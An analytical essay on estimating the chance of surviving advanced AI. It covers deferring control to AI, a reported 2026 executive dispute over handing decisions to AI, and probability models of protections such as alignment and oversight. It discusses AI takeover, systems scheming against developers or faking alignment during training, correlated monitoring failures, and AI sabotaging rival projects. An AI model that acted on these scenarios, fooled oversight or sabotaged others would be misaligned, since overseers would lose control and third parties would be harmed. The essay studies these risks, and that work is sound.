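In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky (2023) avoids the word "plan" because it suggests that humanity will almost certainly fail unless it achieves several unusual goals. He thinks there is a fair chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if people do little out of the ordinary. A commenter raised a danger that the playbook didn't cover. Developers might align an AI of roughly human ability, then find it much better at making AI more capable than at the alignment research and coordination that the next generation will require. Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern.

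An aligned AI could make things worse even while it helps safety researchers. Suppose that dangerous AI and the methods needed to control it are both ten years away. If the aligned AI makes safety research three times as fast and capabilities research ten times as fast, the dangerous AI will arrive in one year, but the methods will not be ready for three years and four months.

Another commenter doubted that a lack of wisdom causes most conflict. He thought people fight mainly because they believe they are competing for limited resources, so the wealth that AI creates should make peace easier. The first commenter answered that Russia and Ukraine both had plenty of natural resources and low birth rates, and that Europe's trade with Russia hadn't prevented the war. The second commenter conceded that prosperity is no "ironclad guarantee", but still thought poverty and insecurity make people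 more extreme. Wealth probably helps, but the leaders who most need persuading may care more about national greatness than about money.

Wei Dai has warned for years that AI could be especially bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. He therefore suggests that if governments pause AI development, they should end the first pause only when people can build aligned AI that is competent at both. That would make later pauses easier to achieve and more useful. His proposal would make wise AI a separate requirement, and a difficult one, because researchers can check a proof or a program much more easily than a piece of philosophy.

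### An enforcer that everyone can trust

A settlement between rivals lasts only if something enforces it. In the hopeful ending of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an American and a Chinese superintelligence make a deal and build a "consensus AI" to enforce the preferences of both forever.

Amadori answers that this assumes the problem is already solved. To build such an enforcer, people or AI systems would need to understand AI deeply enough to write one as ordinary, readable code. Competing developers would know enough to build a superintelligence long before that, and would do so. Amadori makes a similar point about AI systems that enforce deals by monitoring each other. By the time they can make such deals for themselves, they will already be somewhat superhuman or largely running the world, so humanity will need to have already got past war, misaligned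 AI and dictatorship.

This is convincing about a superintelligent enforcer, but Amadori accepts that weaker AI could help people monitor an agreement if they set it up before AI becomes too strong. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose something similar. People need to trust an AI that counts chips in a data centre far less than one that permanently decides what both countries may do, because they can check its counts and replace it if it makes mistakes. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction, listing military enforcement among the possible uses of AI but calling it one of the scariest.

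### What deferring to AI would require

At some point, people may no longer be able to check the AI systems on which they rely. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Greenblatt wrote with Julian Stastny in February 2026, considers what would have to be true before people could safely let AI take over the management of AI risk. *Deferring* here means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. People would still decide how the world should be governed in the long run, and could still correct the AI. For this to go well, the AI systems must:

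1. Not be secretly working against people.
2. Do good work even when nobody can check it, including philosophy and strategy.
3. Stay aligned while doing the equivalent of decades of human work.
4. Deal with outside dangers, such as rival projects and terrorists, in time.

The first AIs to be handed control needn't be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser, and those successors do the same for the next generation. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but doesn't know how hard it is to reach. He would hand over to AI that is only about as capable as the best human experts, because more capable systems are harder to align and AI at that level might already work more than 30 times as fast as people.

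Staying in the basin takes extra work, so a careful developer could lose its lead. Suppose a reckless rival needs four months to reach some level of ability. If safety adds 50% to the work, a careful developer with the same resources needs six months, so it must start two months ahead. If safety takes ten times as much work as capabilities, which Greenblatt considers possible, the careful developer needs 44 months. The AI systems could gain time by negotiating with foreign rivals, sabotaging them, or sharing better safety methods with everyone, though sabotage might cause the war that Amadori fears.

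Greenblatt guesses that AI systems with a good start and a lead of about a month would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. This supports the optimists' claim that alignment makes the later requirements much easier to meet. But his estimate assumes the good start, which he thinks would be difficult to achieve in a hurry. If the chance of a good start were only 50%, a 90% chance of success after it would make the overall chance 45%. His essay also mostly sets aside the problem of AI scheming against its developers, although he considers it a large part of the difficulty. Greenblatt would much prefer to have more time, and recommends deferring to AI systems quickly only if people can't get more time.

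### The dispute of November 2026

Whether people should hand over such decisions became a public argument in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. They think that if AI can likewise prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

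Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. At other times, Amodei had said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

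Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism.

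The executives' stated positions on who should govern are close, but they leave open when a series of tasks amounts to governing. An AI's tasks could include deciding when to build its successor and how to deal with a foreign rival, and few governments make more important decisions. Amodei also warned against letting AI build new generations of AI without meaningful human supervision, because their abilities might then grow faster than people could control. Full deference in Greenblatt's sense would go against this warning, since AI would do nearly all of this work. People would keep the right to intervene, but might not understand enough to use it well. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

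Whether successful deference to AI is a good outcome depends on whether a good outcome requires people to stay in charge. The same is true of any world run by aligned AI. Deference differs from an AI takeover because people would have chosen it and could reverse that choice.

### Which conditions AI could secure, and in what order

Aligned AI is most likely to secure the conditions that depend on knowledge and work, and least likely to secure those that depend on who holds power. This suggests an order in which people would have to meet them:

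| When | Condition | How AI could help | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI is powerful enough to decide who rules | No small group seizes power | Draft rules and check AI systems for hidden loyalties | Agree on limits and spread control |
| While AI is too weak to take over | Software is secure and governments can verify agreements | Find flaws, monitor chips, help negotiate | Install the repairs and want an agreement |
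| When AI matches the best experts | The next systems are aligned, and defences against new weapons hold | Do most of the research | Hold development back and judge the results |
| After superintelligence is aligned | The aftermath is stable and people use their power well | Advise on almost everything | Avoid irreversible choices until then |

The second row looks most achievable, at least for software, as the PHP repairs suggest. Verification could also come early, but AI can't make two governments want an agreement. Carlsmith and the pessimists disagree most about the third row, because it requires AI that can do the research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Defences against biological weapons also depend on factories, laboratories and laws, so they may lag behind the research.

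A reckless actor could appear at any stage. Aligned AI could make safe methods cheaper and warn developers about the danger, but a developer determined to ignore the warnings will remain a threat until defences are strong enough or governments stop it.

A forecaster who assumes that alignment succeeds should therefore become considerably more hopeful about avoiding misuse and about the long-term aftermath, somewhat more hopeful about containing reckless actors, and no more hopeful about preventing coups, since obedient AI is what a would-be dictator needs. These increases should be smaller if the estimate for alignment already relies on help from AI. If that help fails, aligned AI, the most powerful source of help on the optimists' list, will never be available for the other conditions.

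## Checking the total with a worked estimate and the opposite structure

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that humanity survives advanced AI. She uses the definition of survival in Cappelen and colleagues' *AI Survival Stories*, which covers a few thousand years. She thinks survival requires four things: alignment works, no reckless actor causes a disaster, nobody uses AI for a catastrophic attack, and the aftermath is stable. She is moderately hopeful about all four and gives each a 70% chance.

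### From 24% to 49%

Her first total treats the requirements as independent:

0.7⁴ = 0.24.

But she expects competent institutions to help with all four, so she adds a common factor. In half of possible worlds each requirement has a 90% chance, and in the other half 50%, which keeps the average at 70%:

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ = 0.36.

She also doubts that every item is strictly necessary, and guesses that people would have a 20% chance of surviving if at least one of them failed:

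0.36 + 0.64 × 0.20 = 0.49.

She went from expecting disaster to roughly even odds without changing her mind about any single requirement. The common factor added 12 percentage points and the last correction added 13. But if she had made the last correction first, it would have added 15 points and the common factor just under 10.

The common factor also affects the 20% chance of surviving a failure. Nearly three-quarters of the failures occur in the less competent worlds, where people are also less likely to recover. If people survive a failure 30% of the time in competent worlds and 10% of the time in the others, the total is 46% instead of 49%.

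She could also replace the common factor with a different link between the requirements. Suppose that success at alignment raises the other three to 90% each, because aligned AI helps with them. The chance that all four hold is then

0.7 × 0.9³ = 0.51.

This 51% is 27 points above the independent figure, and the 20% correction raises it to 61%. Counting the help from aligned AI changes the answer more than either of the other steps, so how much aligned AI would help with everything else is the most important question in her estimate. Using 90% throughout may be too generous. If help from AI raises the chance of containing reckless actors to only 75%, the 51% falls to 43%.

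The change also implicitly assumes that each of the other three requirements has only a 23% chance when alignment fails, which is what keeps their average at 70%. If she thinks they would still have a 50% chance in that case, their average is 78%, and part of the improvement comes from her becoming more optimistic about them.

Her starting figures matter about as much as these corrections. If she keeps the common factor and the 20% but lowers the probability of every requirement by ten percentage points in both kinds of world, the 49% falls to 37%. If she raises them all by ten points instead, it rises to 65%.

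### Four protections, any one of which is enough

A good way to check such a total is to estimate the same outcome with the opposite structure, where any one of several protections is enough. *AI Survival Stories* uses four: a *technical plateau* (scientific barriers), a *cultural plateau* (a ban on the research), *alignment* (AI systems with harmless goals) and *oversight* (detecting and disabling dangerous systems).

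Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. If the first lands heads, humanity survives and nobody needs to toss the second. Only four tails in a row bring destruction, or "doom". The probability of doom is therefore

P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | all the others fail).

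The paper argues that each protection has a serious weakness. A technical plateau has to prevent more than superintelligence, since millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. It also has to last for thousands of years, so a shortage of training data in the next few decades gives little reassurance.

A ban is one of the alternatives on this list, but it also requires three things to go right. Decision-makers must believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and manage to coordinate. An accident might persuade them, but the most likely accidents are too small to lead to a ban.

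Oversight relies on parts that can fail, such as a person who must notice the problem and a switch that must work. Small risks add up over thousands of years. Safety methods may usually keep up with new AI abilities, but a long enough series of short lapses would still be fatal.

Alignment is the most disputed of the four. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for scarce resources and to resist human control. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict need not end in destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and favour their own citizens, but that alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Power is useful, but that doesn't show how much of it an AI would seek. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but gaining more isn't always in his interest.

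In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that countries deter each other because their powers are comparable, while humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also say they never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely to work. Their arguments are reasons not to give alignment a 90% chance of working, but they don't show that the chance is 10%.

The paper calculates the result for five imaginary forecasters. Each percentage is the chance that a protection works when those above it have failed.

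| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Doom** | **0.01%** | **6%** | **22%** | **48%** | **66%** |

The strong optimist gives each protection nine times the chance that the pessimist does, so their estimates of the chance of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. Even a single person who is unsure, and gives each protection somewhere between 5% and 25%, ends up with a chance of doom anywhere from 32% to 81%.

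Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and think the chance of doom is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of stopping AI from becoming extremely powerful, alignment or oversight must work more than 75% of the time in the remaining cases to keep the chance of doom below 5%. That requirement depends heavily on the 80% estimate. Someone who gives the plateaus only a 20% chance would need alignment or oversight to work about 94% of the time.

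### What a 49% chance of survival implies

The forecaster's 49% leaves a 51% chance of doom, slightly more than the cultural plateau fan's. Since 0.85⁴ is about 0.52, she would get roughly the same 51% if each of the four protections failed 85% of the time. She can check her total by asking whether she believes that each protection has only about a 15% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed.

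She and *AI Survival Stories* use "alignment" in different senses. In her list, it means that researchers find a method that works, and she gave this a 70% chance. In the paper, it means that the goals of extremely powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity for thousands of years, whoever builds them. That is closer to her whole list, which has a 36% chance of holding. So her 70% doesn't limit the chance of doom to 30%, even if alignment in the paper's sense is enough on its own for survival.

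She can therefore enter 36% for alignment. Her total then implies that the technical plateau, the ban and oversight together give a 20% chance of survival when her list fails, or about 7% each. If she thinks 7% is about right for each, the two estimates agree.

But suppose that when she considers them one at a time, she gives the technical plateau 10%, a ban 20% and oversight 20%. The chance of doom is then

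0.9 × 0.8 × 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.37,

and survival has a 63% chance instead of 49%. Averaging the two answers would hide the mistake. Either her 20% for surviving a failure was too low, or she was too generous to the protections, perhaps because she pictured a ban that lasts for decades rather than millennia.

Dung (2025) proposes a similar check in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*. A list of ways to survive may leave some out, so it tends to make doom look too likely and gives an upper bound. A list of ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound because it may also be incomplete. If the disasters the forecaster can describe add up to 15%, her probability of doom should lie between 15% and 51%. If they add up to 60%, at least one of her estimates is wrong. These bounds hold only if she has estimated the listed items correctly, so even a wide range may not contain the true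 probability.

Dung's example of a missing way to survive is a world with many superhuman AI systems. Some or all of them might be misaligned and beyond human control, but each would stop the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add this as a fifth protection and accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high. In their comparison, if someone lists the obvious reasons why a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, the friend is unlikely to stay away for any other reason. The comparison is weak because people know from experience why friends miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superintelligence.

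Grossi argues that adding an entry for "other ways to survive" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can know what to put in it. For the moderate optimist, one extra entry at 50% halves the chance of doom to about 3%. If that entry contains four separate possibilities at 50% each, the chance falls to 0.4%. The forecaster's 20% for surviving a failure has the same weakness to the extent that it stands for possibilities she can't describe.

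### Correlation works in opposite directions

The table shows what happens to four items, each with a 70% chance, as they become more closely connected. The middle column uses the forecaster's common factor.

| Chance of survival | Independent | Common factor | All hold or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four are required | 24% | 36% | 70% |
| Any one is enough | 99.2% | 96.9% | 70% |

Correlation raises the chance of a good outcome in the first row and lowers it in the second, as it does when safeguards tend to fail together. The drop from 99.2% to 96.9% makes disaster almost four times as likely, raising its probability from 0.8% to 3.1%.

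The pattern follows from a general theorem in the mathematics of reliability, given in lecture notes by Huseby and Dahl. The theorem concerns *associated* components, which roughly means that their successes tend to go together. A system that needs every such component to work is at least as reliable as a calculation that assumes independence would suggest, while a system that needs only one is at most as reliable as such a calculation would suggest. Someone who wrongly assumes independence will therefore be too pessimistic with a list of requirements and too optimistic with a list of protections. Part of the gap between two such estimates may come from that mistake.

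How closely the protections are connected is partly an empirical question. Three of the seven alignment techniques that Dung and Mai compare are cheap and fit easily into the way companies now train AI. Developers can reward answers that people rate highly, use another AI to do the rating, or have a weaker system supervise the training of a stronger one. Of the seven dangerous conditions in the paper, five could defeat all three:

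- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

A company that uses all three techniques therefore gets much less protection than three independent layers would provide. The techniques that share fewer weaknesses tend to have greater drawbacks. One of them, "Scientist AI", is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. It is the only one of the seven techniques that avoids the last condition on the list, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so companies would be tempted to use something else.

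Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. In the first, two AI systems debate each other before a human judge, which might expose deception. In the second, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Both could still fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations.

Experiments with software have measured how often separately written programs fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic test by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models. When they combined five programs by majority vote, reliability improved less than half as much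 as it would have if the failures were independent. Ordinary programs don't try to deceive anyone, so these results are weak evidence about misaligned AI. But they are a reason to doubt that several AI systems watching each other are as good as several independent guards.

The protections in *AI Survival Stories* are connected too. Grossi points out that many methods of overseeing AI would rely on aligned AI, so they fail whenever alignment fails. If these make up half of all oversight methods, someone who gave oversight a 50% chance of working should lower that to 25% once alignment has failed. The moderate optimist's chance of doom then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. A failed attempt at a ban might also weaken oversight if research funding disappears and powerful AI arrives anyway, because people would have only outdated tools for controlling it.

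The forecaster should therefore ask whether her 20% for oversight already assumes that alignment has failed. If it doesn't, and the right figure is 10%, her second estimate falls from 63% to 58%.

### Errors to look for

Four mistakes are especially common in these estimates, and each can change the total a great deal.

Yudkowsky warns in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that a list may be padded, so that middling answers drive the total down. Splitting one item is a good check for this. If the forecaster divides misuse into biological attacks, cyberattacks and attacks with other weapons, the three probabilities must still multiply to 70%, which means about 89% each. If she instead writes 70% for each because it feels more comfortable, her total falls from 24% to 12%, although she has learned nothing new about the danger.

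An item may also appear twice under different names. To find overlaps, she can imagine one disaster and count how many of her requirements it violates. Suppose a careless state builds a rogue superintelligence ten years after other developers have solved alignment. She could count this under reckless actors or under an unstable aftermath, and if she lowered both figures because of it, she counted it twice. If she assigns it to reckless actors, she might raise her figure for the aftermath to 90%, which would raise her first total from 24% to 31%. Optimists can make the same mistake with corrections. The common factor and the help from aligned AI may describe some of the same connections, so she can't simply apply both.

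Someone making the estimate may set the later probabilities without assuming that the earlier requirements have been met. Yudkowsky and Soares both use the example of Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four of them, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver imagined the later stages without updating his view of Trump as a candidate who would already have passed the earlier ones. This mistake is hard to avoid because people revise their beliefs less for a surprise they imagine than for one they see.

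The forecaster can check her last figure by picturing a world that has already met the other three requirements. Given her common factor, that world is probably one of the competent ones, so its chance of meeting the fourth requirement is 84% rather than 70%. Leaving the figure at 70% is a mistake, but multiplying stages is fine in itself. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied stages all the time.

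Finally, the forecaster may change which outcome she is estimating partway through. She began with survival, but the requirement of a stable aftermath can easily make her think of a flourishing future. She might then lower that requirement to 50% because of the danger of a permanent human dictatorship, even though people could survive under one. If she still adds a 20% chance of survival after a failure, the total with independent requirements is 34% instead of 39%, and it is no longer the chance of either survival or flourishing. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their own definition leaves out a future in which people live on for a very long time with very low welfare, so their figures can't be compared directly with estimates that count such a future as a failure.

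The time limit can change just as easily. The forecaster's target covers a few thousand years, so a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophic misuse until 2100 can't be used as the chance of avoiding it until the year 5000.
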